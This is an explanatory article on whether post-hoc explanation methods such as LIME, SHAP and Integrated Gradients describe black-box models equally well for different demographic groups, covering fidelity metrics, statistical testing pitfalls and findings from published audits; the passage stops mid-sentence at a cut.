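# Unequal quality of AI explanations across groups of people

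## What a post-hoc explanation is and how it can be worse for one group

Banks, hospitals and courts use predictive models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, a patient has a disease or a defendant will reoffend. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning their users cannot see directly how they work. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because it is proprietary. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's decision that a separate method produces after the model is built. Doctors, loan officers and auditors read these explanations to judge how far to rely on a prediction. The explanations are approximations, and their quality can vary with the person concerned. For example,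 a method may describe the model accurately for men but badly for women.

A woman applies for a bank loan (the figures in this example are invented). Her file lists her income, her debts, her years in her present job and her late payments. The bank's model gives her a score of 0.42, and the bank lends only above 0.60, so the loan officer has to turn her down. The officer can see the file and the score, but not how the model got the score from the file. An explanation method produces a list: late payments lowered the score by 0.16, income lowered it by 0.12, and the other features made no difference. A list like this is called a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on one prediction.

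### How the common methods work

One widely used method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It works without access to the inside of the model, by sending the model cases and collecting the scores.

1. LIME perturbs the case: it generates a large number of fictional applicants whose features differ from hers in various ways.
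2. It sends each fictional applicant to the black box and records the score.
3. It weights the fictional applicants by closeness, so that those who resemble her count for more.
4. It fits a line, or more exactly a linear model with a few features, to the weighted scores. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

The fitted model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box. LIME chooses it by solving

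ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here x is the applicant, f is the black box, G is the family of simple models and g is one of them. The function π gives the closeness weights. L measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant. For each fictional applicant, it takes the difference between the two models' scores, squares it and multiplies it by the weight, then adds up the results. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K features and to infinity beyond that, which caps the number of features at K. A small L means high fidelity, the term for how well an explanation matches what the model does. A low cap keeps the explanation sparse. The two aims can conflict, because a line with three features may be easy to read but miss much of what the model does.

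*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default version of LIME for data in tables, such as loan files. That version splits each numerical feature into four ranges, using the quartiles of the training data. To make a fictional applicant, it picks a range at random for each feature and then draws a value inside it. The line that LIME fits takes account only of whether each value falls in the same range as the real applicant's. As a result, applicants whose features all fall in the same ranges get essentially the same explanation, and a small rise in income that crosses a boundary can change the explanation completely.

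Closeness is also looser than the word "local" implies. Christoph Molnar notes in his textbook chapter *LIME* that the software sets the width of the neighbourhood at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, for no known reason, and that a different width can reverse an explanation. If that width is used in the weighting formula that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a fictional applicant who differs from the real one in every feature still has a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for a full match.

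SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Say the average is 0.70 and only income and late payments matter. Knowing her income alone moves the expected score to 0.62, knowing her late payments alone moves it to 0.58, and knowing both gives 0.42. If income comes first, it accounts for a drop of 0.08 and late payments for 0.20. If late payments come first, they account for 0.12 and income for 0.16. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives income −0.12 and late payments −0.16. In general, with M features, the value for feature i is

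φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The values always add up to the difference between the score and the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other attribution of this additive form has that property together with two further ones: a feature absent from the case gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The price is computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the software samples. One common version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted line much as LIME does, with weights chosen to recover the game-theoretic values.

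Gradient methods do need access to the inside of the model, usually a neural network. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the score changes as that feature rises slightly, and the simplest method reports just that. It fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example: the score climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For a case with the value 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for the result. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (for images, often a black picture), moves in a straight line to the actual case x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

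IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the case, each with random noise added.

These methods can disagree even when each works exactly as designed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two features. When the features have the values 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the feature with the value 1, while the game-theoretic rule splits it evenly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline and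 the meaning of an "absent" feature. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading attributions as causes. The applicant cannot tell from a value of −0.16 for late payments how her score would change if she paid on time from now on.

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. A global surrogate imitates the black box over all cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built one for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk. They fitted a single decision tree to the forest's outputs, sampling new cases as they went to avoid overfitting. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) restates the usual justification for surrogates,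 which is that people can read the surrogate in place of the black box if the two are similar enough.

### How one group can get worse explanations

Rudin objects that no post-hoc explanation can match the model everywhere, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader looking at a single case may not know whether the explanation is wrong there. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a partial answer. LIME can estimate how closely its explanation matches the model around a given case, and the software can show the reader that estimate.

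The 10% of cases where the surrogate and the model disagree need not be spread evenly across groups. Suppose that nine in ten of a bank's applicants are men. A surrogate that matches the model on 92% of the men and 72% of the women still scores 90% overall, and the bank would see only the 90%. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) illustrate the same situation in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. In their figure, a curved boundary separates the patients a black box labels healthy from those it labels unhealthy, and a straight line serves as the explanation. The line follows the curve closely for one group and cuts across it for the other. Nobody designed the line to neglect the second group, but a straight line can't follow the curve closely for both.

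*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses a medical example to show how such a gap could do harm. A model helps doctors diagnose a disease, but it relies on spurious features such as the hospital's name and the patient's zip code. Each prediction comes with a post-hoc explanation. For male patients, the explanations accurately list hospital name and zip code as the top features, so the doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations wrongly list fever and heart rate. The doctors find these reasons sensible, accept the predictions and misdiagnose more women than men.

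The scenario is simplified, as Dai and colleagues note. It assumes that the errors in the women's explanations make the model look better than it is, and that the doctors act on those explanations. If the model were sound and the errors made it look unreliable, the doctors would instead reject good predictions for women. In either case, the doctors can tell when to trust the model for men but not for women.

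### Fair models, truthful explanations and equally good explanations

The model in the doctor example need not treat women worse than men. It uses the same bad features for everybody and could have the same error rate for both sexes. A model's fairness depends on its decisions and the grounds for them, and part of it can be assessed without an explanation. For example, anyone who has the bank's decisions and the sex of each applicant can calculate the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

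Many people outside the bank have no such data and may hope to learn from the explanations whether the model is unfair. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) suggests that, for data in tables, explanations may often fail to show this, because they do not necessarily preserve the fairness properties of the black box. Dai and colleagues point to work in which researchers built openly discriminatory models so that LIME and SHAP would hide the discrimination. Rudin describes the reverse case, in which a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history without using race, but its surrogate may use race because race correlates with both. The surrogate could match the model's predictions well and still give a judge a false account of how the model reached them.

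The subject here is a separate question, whether explanations imitate the model equally well for all groups, regardless of whether the model is fair. An explanation can do so unequally and still report the model's unfairness correctly, or do so equally and misreport it. Suppose a black box approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. One surrogate copies every decision about the men, but among the women it turns ten approvals into rejections and ten rejections into approvals. It still approves 60 men and 50 women, so it reports the model's parity gap correctly, although its fidelity is 100% for men and 80% for women. Another surrogate turns ten of the men's approvals into rejections and swaps five decisions each way among the women. Its fidelity is 90% for both groups, yet it approves 50 of each and so shows no gap. The parity gap a surrogate shows depends on the direction of its errors, a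 relation that Balagopalan and colleagues prove in general.

The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group, which is defined by a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Both get the loan, but one explanation shows a heavier penalty for debt and the other shows a larger reward for income. Popoola and Sheppard call this unfairness of explanation. But if the model does weigh debt differently for the two groups, accurate explanations should differ too. The fault is then in the model, and making the explanations look alike would hide it.

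Better predictions do not automatically bring more equal explanations either. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), the language model RoBERTa classified text better than its predecessor BERT, but the plausibility of its explanations still differed clearly between demographic groups.

Systematic study of whether explanations are equally good for all groups began in 2022 with two concurrent papers, one by Dai and colleagues and one by Balagopalan and colleagues. Each paper cites the other. Balagopalan and colleagues focused on fidelity, while Dai and colleagues also measured other aspects of quality, including stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

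### The people described and the people who read

In the doctor example, the women are the described group because the explanations are about their cases, though the women may never see them. The doctors are the readers. Readers also fall into groups, and an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model can help some groups and mislead others. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for this in 2016 when they wrote that interpretability depends on the audience. They suggested that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to follow a small network of probabilities, while a layperson would do better with a few weighted features.

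Other differences between people matter besides expertise. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers and asked them to judge whether a machine-learning system was fair. The workers' reactions to the styles varied with their prior positions on algorithmic fairness. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" to mean that all groups are equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, and they argue that equal attributions do not ensure this.

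Researchers have to look for a gap differently in each case. To compare described groups, they can run the black box and the explanation method on a set of files and check how well the two match for each group, without readers. To compare reader groups, they have to show the same explanation to different people and observe what those people understand or decide. The rejected loan applicant may belong to both kinds of group. If the bank sends her the list of features, she can lose out because the list describes the model poorly for people like her, or because it is written for a loan officer.

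## How gaps in explanation quality are measured

To compare described groups, a researcher scores the quality of each explanation, averages the scores within each group and compares the averages. The result can mislead because a score can depend on something other than the quality of the explanation, and two averages can differ by chance.

### Agreement between surrogate and model

The simplest kind of fidelity is agreement. Let f(x) be the black box's output for person x and g(x) the surrogate's. Balagopalan and colleagues average a performance score L over N people:

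Fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ))

If L is 1 when the two decisions match and 0 when they differ, fidelity is the share of people on whom the surrogate and the black box agree. It does not measure whether the decision was right for the person. When the models give probabilities, a threshold is needed to turn them into decisions, and Balagopalan and colleagues chose 0.5. They also report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random person the black box accepted than to a random person it rejected. Their last version, the mean error, averages g(x) − f(x). Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the mean error can be zero even if the surrogate often differs from the black box.

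Balagopalan and colleagues check each LIME surrogate only on the person it explains, not on the fictional neighbours. This is a weak test, because a line can give the right score at one point and still get wrong the slopes that make up the explanation. With all features included, SHAP always passes, because its values and baseline add up exactly to the model's score. The gap between groups is then zero, but this doesn't show whether SHAP divides the score among the features equally well for both groups.

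### Tests that change the input

A feature attribution needs a test that uses its ranking of the features. If the ranking is right, changing the features at the bottom should hardly move the model's score. Dai and colleagues keep the k features with the largest importance as they are, add a little random noise to all the others and record how far the model's probability h moves:

Prediction gap(x) = average of |h(x) − h(x̃)|

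Here x̃ is a noisy copy of x. They set k to 5 and made 1,000 copies of each case. A low prediction gap is good. Despite its name, the prediction gap is a score for a single explanation, and it must be averaged by group before groups can be compared.

The score also depends on how sharply the model's prediction changes around the person. If a model gives nearly every man a probability of 0.99 and small changes to the inputs make no difference, any list of five features, even a random one, will have a prediction gap near zero for men. If the model's predictions change sharply around women, equally good lists will look worse for them. One check is to score random lists for each group too and see how much better the real explanations do.

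Researchers who work with text remove words. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, compare explanations of sentences about men and about women. Let p be the model's probability for the correct class and r the words that the explanation ranks highest:

Comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without r)

Sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(r alone)

Dhaini and colleagues use sentences such as "She is cynically false about her childhood", which the model has to classify by gender. As an example with invented figures, the model might give "female" a probability of 0.98, and the explanation might highlight "she" and "her". Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when those two words are removed. If it falls to 0.52, comprehensiveness is 0.46. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only those two words are kept. If it falls to 0.97, sufficiency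 is 0.01. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. They repeat both tests with ten different cut-offs for what counts as a top word, and average the results.

A sentence with its pronouns cut out is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the probability may fall because the input is strange. The "soft" versions of the two tests try to avoid this. They leave every word in place but blank out part of the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. For soft sufficiency, the share that survives equals the word's importance score, and for soft comprehensiveness that is the share that goes. The formulas are

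Soft comprehensiveness = max(0, p(original) − p(masked))

Soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(original) − p(masked))

so a good explanation scores high on both. The main text of *Gender Bias in Explainability* nevertheless lists low soft sufficiency as better. Anyone who wants to know which gender that measure favours should go back to the formula.

For a few models, such as logistic regression, the true weights ω are known, and Dai and colleagues compare them directly with the explanation's weights w:

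Top-k overlap = (number of features in the top k of both w and ω) / k

If four of the top five features agree, the overlap is 0.8. This measure can mislead because the weights of a logistic regression are the same for everybody, while some attributions are meant to differ from person to person. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large its weight. Overlap can differ between groups just because one group's incomes are closer to the average, even when the explanations for both groups are correct.

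### Stability, consistency and sparsity

Dai and colleagues measure stability by its opposite. They add noise to all the features, explain the noisy copy and compare the two explanations:

Instability(x) = average of ‖E(x) − E(x̃)‖₁

E(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the double bars with the small 1 denote the sum of the absolute changes. If income moves from −0.12 to −0.05 and late payments from −0.16 to −0.20, the total is 0.11. Dhaini and colleagues use a harsher version called sensitivity. They search for the small change in the input that alters the explanation most, then divide the size of the resulting change in the explanation by the size of the original explanation. Without that division, a group with larger attributions will tend to look less stable.

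Inconsistency has the same form, except that the input stays the same and only the random seed changes. It measures how much explanations vary because of randomness in methods such as LIME. Dai and colleagues describe how a gap in inconsistency between groups could do harm: a careful doctor might run each explanation several times, use it only if the runs agree, and so use explanations much more for one group than for another.

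The last measure counts how many features an explanation uses:

Complexity(x) = number of features with importance above t

An explanation is sparse if few features have an importance above a threshold t, which Dai and colleagues set to 0.01. As printed, their formula leaves out features with a large negative importance. Dhaini and colleagues instead use absolute values and report the count as a share of all words.

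Dai and colleagues point out that unequal sparsity is not a fault in itself, because the model may really use more features for one group. For example, a bank's model might score applicants with a long credit history almost entirely on their late payments, and recent immigrants, who have no such history, on income, savings, rent and job. An accurate explanation would list one feature for the first applicants and four for the second. Cutting the second list to one feature would equalise sparsity but lower fidelity. The longer list still takes more effort to read, so the gap can be a disadvantage even when both explanations are accurate. Unequal stability can also reflect how the model works. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly around one group's cases, an accurate explanation has to change abruptly too.

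### From scores to gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues define two summaries. In both, F is the fidelity over all people, Fⱼ is the fidelity in group j, and G is the number of groups.

Maximum gap from average = the largest value of F − Fⱼ over all groups

Mean gap among groups = the average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all G(G − 1)/2 pairs of groups

The first measure compares the worst-explained group with the overall figure a bank might advertise. The second gives every pair of groups equal weight, whatever the groups' sizes.

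With two groups, one summary determines the other once their sizes are known. Let s be the share of people in the better-explained group. Overall fidelity is the weighted average s × F(better) + (1 − s) × F(worse). Subtracting F(worse) leaves

Maximum gap from average = s × [F(better) − F(worse)]

In the earlier example of a bank where nine in ten applicants are men, the surrogate matches the model on 92% of the men and 72% of the women, or 90% overall. The mean gap among groups is 20 points, and the maximum gap from average is 90 − 72 = 18 points. If the figures are swapped, so that the men have 72% and the women 92%, overall fidelity falls to 74%. The mean gap among groups is still 20 points, but the maximum gap from average is only 74 − 72 = 2 points, because the group with the worse explanations is now the men, who make up most of the average.

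The identity can also be used to tell which group had worse explanations. For LIME explanations of a neural network on Adult, a standard dataset of income records, Balagopalan and colleagues report a maximum gap from average of 6.9 points and a difference between the sexes of 20.6 points. The ratio of these figures is about one third, which matches women's share of the dataset, so women must have been the better-explained group. The identity does not hold for AUROC, because overall AUROC is not a weighted average of the groups' values.

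With more than two groups, the mean gap can hide one group's low fidelity. If a third group with 90% fidelity is added to the groups above with 92% and 72%, the pairwise differences are 2, 20 and 18 points. The mean gap falls from 20 to 13.3 points, although the lowest group's fidelity is still 72%. A table of each group's fidelity and size avoids these problems.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a surrogate has a true fidelity of 85% for both men and women, and a researcher tests it on 100 of each. The number of matches will seldom be exactly 85 in both samples. The difference between the two percentages has a standard error of

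√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.050, or about 5 points.

When there is no true gap between the groups, the signed difference averages zero over many repetitions, but the absolute difference averages about 0.8 times the standard error, or 4 points, because it cannot be negative. With 1,000 people in each group, it would still average 1.3 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that sampling noise inflates the usual summaries of differences between groups. They study the accuracy of models, but fidelity measured as agreement has the same mathematical form. For summaries that use absolute values, they argue that the average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, and that noise makes it strictly larger. They also show that the expected measured variance between groups exactly equals the true variance plus the average sampling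 variance of the groups' scores. The excess is largest when some groups are small.

A test of whether an absolute gap exceeds zero proves little, because an absolute gap can't be negative. Balagopalan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives the probability of results at least this far above zero if each value were as likely to be negative as positive. For five positive values, that probability is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 0.031, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. The test uses only signs and ranks, so five gaps of 0.1 points give the same result as five gaps of 20 points. If the tested values were the absolute gaps that their formula defines, nearly any gap would pass. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of written justifications, runs a similar test and reports that all eight of its measures pass.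 The same caution applies if its disparities are absolute values.

The size of a gap is then better evidence than its p-value. The Adult test set had nearly 4,900 people. At a fidelity of 85%, chance would produce a gap of about one point in a set of that size, so a gap of 20.6 points is far too large to be noise. The recidivism test set had only about 615 people. At a fidelity of 95%, chance would produce a gap of about 1.4 points between two equal halves of that set, and the LIME gaps on it ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points.

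### Shuffling the group labels

If the surrogate's predictions match the model's for 88 of 100 men and 82 of 100 women, the observed gap is 6 percentage points. A permutation test compares this gap with the gaps that arise by chance when the group labels in the same data are randomly shuffled.

1. Compute the real difference, which is 6 points.
2. Put all 200 people in one pool. Each keeps their own result, match or no match.
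3. Deal out the labels "man" and "woman" again at random, 100 of each, and compute the difference between the new groups.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

In this example, about 32% of shuffles give a difference of 6 points or more, so the data provide no good evidence of a gap. They don't show that the groups are equal either, since samples of this size could easily miss a true gap of 6 points. The difference would have to be at least 12 points for fewer than one shuffle in twenty to match it. The method also works for the maximum gap from average or the mean gap among five groups, because chance inflates the shuffled gaps in the same way as the real one.

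DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, explain when shuffling goes wrong. Strictly, it tests whether the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and a researcher usually wants to know only whether the averages are equal. For matches and mismatches this makes no difference, because the average fixes the whole distribution. For scores such as the prediction gap or instability, two groups can have the same average but a different spread. Imagine 900 men whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and 100 women whose scores have one of 0.15, with equal averages. The true standard error of the difference is 0.015, but the shuffled groups mix men and women and give 0.007. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one about 36% of the time. The remedy is to divide each difference, real or shuffled, by its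 own standard error:

T = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation in a group and n its size. DiCiccio and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, and they warn that some open-source fairness packages include permutation tests that are not valid for their stated use.

The shuffling in a permutation test also has to match the study's design. Most of the sentences that Dhaini and colleagues use come in pairs that differ only in gendered words, but they compare the male and female scores with a Mann-Whitney test, which is made for independent samples and doesn't account for the pairing. A permutation test could swap the labels within each pair, which would remove the effect of differences between pairs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which studies explanations that language models put into words, matches its tests to the design, with separate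 ones for independent, paired and stratified comparisons.

### Overlapping splits, many tests and large samples

Repeating an experiment on the same test set captures the randomness in training and in LIME's sampling, but it doesn't measure how the gap in explanation quality would change with other people in the test set. The logistic regression that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on Adult has an accuracy of 85.3% with a standard deviation of 0.0 over the five replications, which suggests that all five used the same test set.

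Dai and colleagues drew a new split for each of their five trials, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Any two of the training sets share about 80% of their members. The Mann-Whitney test they used treats the five averages for each group as independent, which they are not. Running fifty splits of the same dataset could produce a far smaller p-value without any new data. It is safer to average each person's scores over the runs and treat the person as the unit of analysis.

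Dai and colleagues also ran 162 tests, one for each combination of dataset, model, explanation method and measure, and thirty of them (18.5%) were significant. At the 5% level, about eight would be significant by chance if there were no gaps. Some of the gaps are therefore probably real, but the tests overlap too much to be exact about this, and nobody can tell which of the thirty results are due to chance. Dai and colleagues mention no correction for running so many tests. A common one, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k results if the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 162. With five averages in each group, the smallest p-value the test normally gives is 2/252, or about 0.008. Sixteen of the printed values are that small, but the limit for the sixteenth is 0.005. None of the thirty results would pass, largely because five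 averages per group are too few for a study with so many tests.

Large samples create the opposite problem. With 100,000 people in each group, fidelities of 85.0% and 85.5% differ significantly (p is about 0.002), although half a point would matter to hardly anyone. Dhaini and colleagues therefore report an effect size next to the p-value:

Cohen's d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The half-point difference has a d of 0.014. By convention, a small effect starts at a d of 0.2, which is a gap of about 7 points when fidelity is 85%. Of the 5,040 results in their study, 72.4% were significant, but only 54.8% were significant with a d of at least 0.2 in either direction. The 5,040 results come from running each of 1,008 settings five times, so there are fewer than 5,040 separate findings.

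### Class imbalance and small groups

A surrogate can easily agree with a black box that gives most people the same answer. Suppose the black box accepts 95% of men and 80% of women, and the surrogate accepts everyone. Fidelity is 95% for men and 80% for women, a gap of 15 points, although the surrogate is equally useless for both. One way to remove this effect is to compare fidelity for men and women separately among the people the black box accepts and among those it rejects. DiCiccio and colleagues describe a corresponding permutation test for classifiers, which shuffles group labels only among people with the same outcome. For a surrogate, the black box's decision takes the place of the outcome.

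AUROC gives the accept-everyone surrogate 0.5 for both groups, so it shows no gap, but it becomes unstable when one answer is rare. Balagopalan and colleagues used a dataset of law students in which 95% pass the bar exam, and models trained on it without adjustment predicted failure for less than 1%. If a group of 200 has two predicted failures, a change in the surrogate's score for one of them can move the group's AUROC by up to 0.5. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by training the models on extra copies of the records of students who failed. Without this step, a decision-tree surrogate for a neural network had a mean gap among racial groups of 21.7 points in AUROC and 3.9 points in accuracy.

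Combining attributes such as race and sex quickly produces small groups. In the Adult dataset, according to Lum and colleagues, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. With 50 people and a true fidelity of 85%, the standard error of the measured fidelity is 5 percentage points. If ten such groups all had the same true fidelity, the lowest measured fidelity would on average be almost 8 points below the mean.

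Balagopalan and colleagues left out combined groups because of sample size. Lum and colleagues object that dropping small groups can marginalise them further, since nobody then checks how the system treats them. They also warn against relying on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing one. Each draw adds more noise, so the intervals lie too high and often miss the true value. They instead take the variance between groups and subtract the noise from both the original sampling and the bootstrap. On the Adult data, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences in model performance between groups, but the corrected one did not.

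Popoola and Sheppard describe a measure for combined groups that uses empirical-Bayes shrinkage. In general, this technique pulls a group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder the less data the group has. This reduces false alarms but also makes real gaps look smaller in the smallest groups.

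## What audits of tabular, text and image models have found

Most of the evidence on the size of these gaps comes from three audits, two of tabular models in 2022 and one of language models in 2025. Audits of image explanations are rare.

### How often surrogates agree with tabular models

Balagopalan and colleagues used four datasets common in fairness research. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult, 48,842 people), which law students will pass the bar exam (LSAC, 20,427 students), which intensive-care patients will die in the unit (MIMIC, 21,139 patients) and which criminal defendants will reoffend (recidivism, 6,150 defendants). The researchers compared men and women in Adult and MIMIC, five racial groups in LSAC and two in the recidivism data. They left the protected attribute out of all the models.

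For each dataset they trained two black boxes, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer. They used half of the records for training and a tenth as the test set. They explained each black box with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates. The surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

The table shows the LIME results in percentage points of agreement between the surrogate and the black box. "Mean gap" is the mean gap among groups, and "worst group" is the largest gap from the average.

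| Dataset | Logistic regression: mean gap | Logistic regression: worst group | Neural network: mean gap | Neural network: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| LSAC (race) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| MIMIC (sex) | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recidivism (race) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Of the eight black-box models, only the neural networks trained on Adult and LSAC have large gaps. For logistic regression, no gap exceeds 2.4 points.

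In the Adult figures, the ratio of 6.9 to 20.6 implies that LIME explained the network less faithfully for men than for women. Since fidelity for women can't exceed 100%, fidelity for men was at most 79.4%. For at least one man in five, LIME's prediction and the network's fell on different sides of the 0.5 threshold. AUROC, which ignores the threshold, differed by only 3.0 points between the sexes, so LIME put people in nearly the right order for both.

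Part of this gap may come from the different shares of high earners among men and women. The network predicts a high income for about 20% of people and has a parity gap of 16.1 points, which works out to about 25% of men and 9% of women. A surrogate that predicted a low income for everybody would explain nothing, but it would agree with the network on 75% of the men and 91% of the women, a gap of 16 points.

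The gap between the sexes was much smaller for other surrogates of the same network, at 2.4 points for the GAM and 3.4 for the decision tree. These two had an advantage, because Balagopalan and colleagues fitted them to the network's yes-or-no decisions, while LIME fitted the network's probabilities. Still, a user who saw only the LIME figure could wrongly conclude that no method can explain this network equally well for men and women.

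On LSAC, the gap appeared with all three explanation methods. Fidelity in the worst-explained racial group was 21.4 points below average for LIME, 13.5 for the GAM and 11.5 for the tree. The network's own accuracy was also uneven, falling 17.7 points below average for the group of students it classified least accurately.

The LSAC result depends on the network's training data, which included extra copies of the records of students who failed. Without the copies, LIME's mean gap among the racial groups fell from 12.2 to 2.9 points. The explanations had not necessarily improved, because the network then predicted success for nearly everyone, which made it easy to agree with. For the logistic regression, removing the copies widened the gap from 1.5 to 4.6 points.

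A small gap in agreement can also accompany a large gap in AUROC. The decision tree that imitated the logistic regression on MIMIC had a gap between the sexes of 1.2 points in agreement and 8.1 points in AUROC. The regression predicted death for only about 4% of patients, or roughly 85 people in the test set, so the AUROC figure is based on few cases. The regression's parity gap was only 1.4 points, so an audit of its decisions alone would have given no reason to suspect the explanations.

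### Why SHAP passes one kind of test and fails another

Balagopalan and colleagues found that SHAP had a gap of zero between groups in every setting they tried with all features included. But Dai and colleagues found significant differences between groups in 8 of their 27 tests of SHAP and 3 of their 27 tests of LIME.

The two results are compatible because agreement depends only on the sum of the SHAP values, which matches the model's score by construction. If the software had swapped the rejected loan applicant's values for income (−0.12) and late payments (−0.16), the total would still be right, but the list would wrongly show that income lowered her score more than late payments did. Only a test of the individual features can detect such an error.

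Dai and colleagues compared the sexes in two datasets, German Credit (loan applicants) and Student Performance (school results), and racial groups in a third, COMPAS (defendants). The models they explained were a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested MAPLE, another local surrogate, and three gradient methods. The table divides their thirty significant results by measure. About eight of these would be expected by chance alone.

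| Measure | Significant results |
|---|---|
| Prediction gap | 11 of 36 |
| Sparsity | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency | 1 of 36 |
| Overlap with the true weights | 2 of 18 |

Integrated Gradients had the most significant results (9 of 27) and MAPLE the fewest (1 of 27).

Some of these results are probably weak evidence about the quality of the explanations. Both significant results for overlap come from German Credit, one with SHAP and one with Integrated Gradients. The rankings from these two methods are meant to differ from person to person, even in a linear model, so they can't all match one fixed list of weights. In a logistic regression, plain gradients are proportional to the weights for everybody, and they showed no difference between groups on any of the three datasets.

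The results for the prediction gap, the test that adds noise to all but the top five features, raise a different doubt. On Student Performance, the p-values for all six methods were between 0.016 and 0.056 for the neural network, but between 0.54 and 0.70 for the logistic regression. If bad explanations caused the differences between the sexes, methods as different as LIME and SmoothGrad should not give such similar results. A likelier cause is that the network's predictions changed more sharply around students of one sex, whichever five features stayed fixed.

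Dai and colleagues conclude that gaps are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear. This holds for the prediction gap, where 7 of the 11 significant results came from neural networks. Across all measures, however, neural networks and logistic regressions each had 15 significant results. Without the overlap measure, which works only for logistic regression, 18% of the tests on logistic regressions and 21% of the tests on neural networks were significant.

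Both audits tested LIME on recidivism data, and their results agree. Balagopalan and colleagues found gaps of 0.3 and 2.4 points between racial groups, and Dai and colleagues found no significant difference in the prediction gap for either model.

### Language models and sentences about men and women

Dhaini and colleagues extended the question from tables to text by testing five language models: BERT, the smaller TinyBERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa. FairBERTa's developers had replaced gendered words in its training text with neutral ones to reduce bias. RoBERTa-large, the biggest of the five, has about 355 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The six explanation methods were LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and variants of the last two that multiply the result by the input.

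They used three sources of text:

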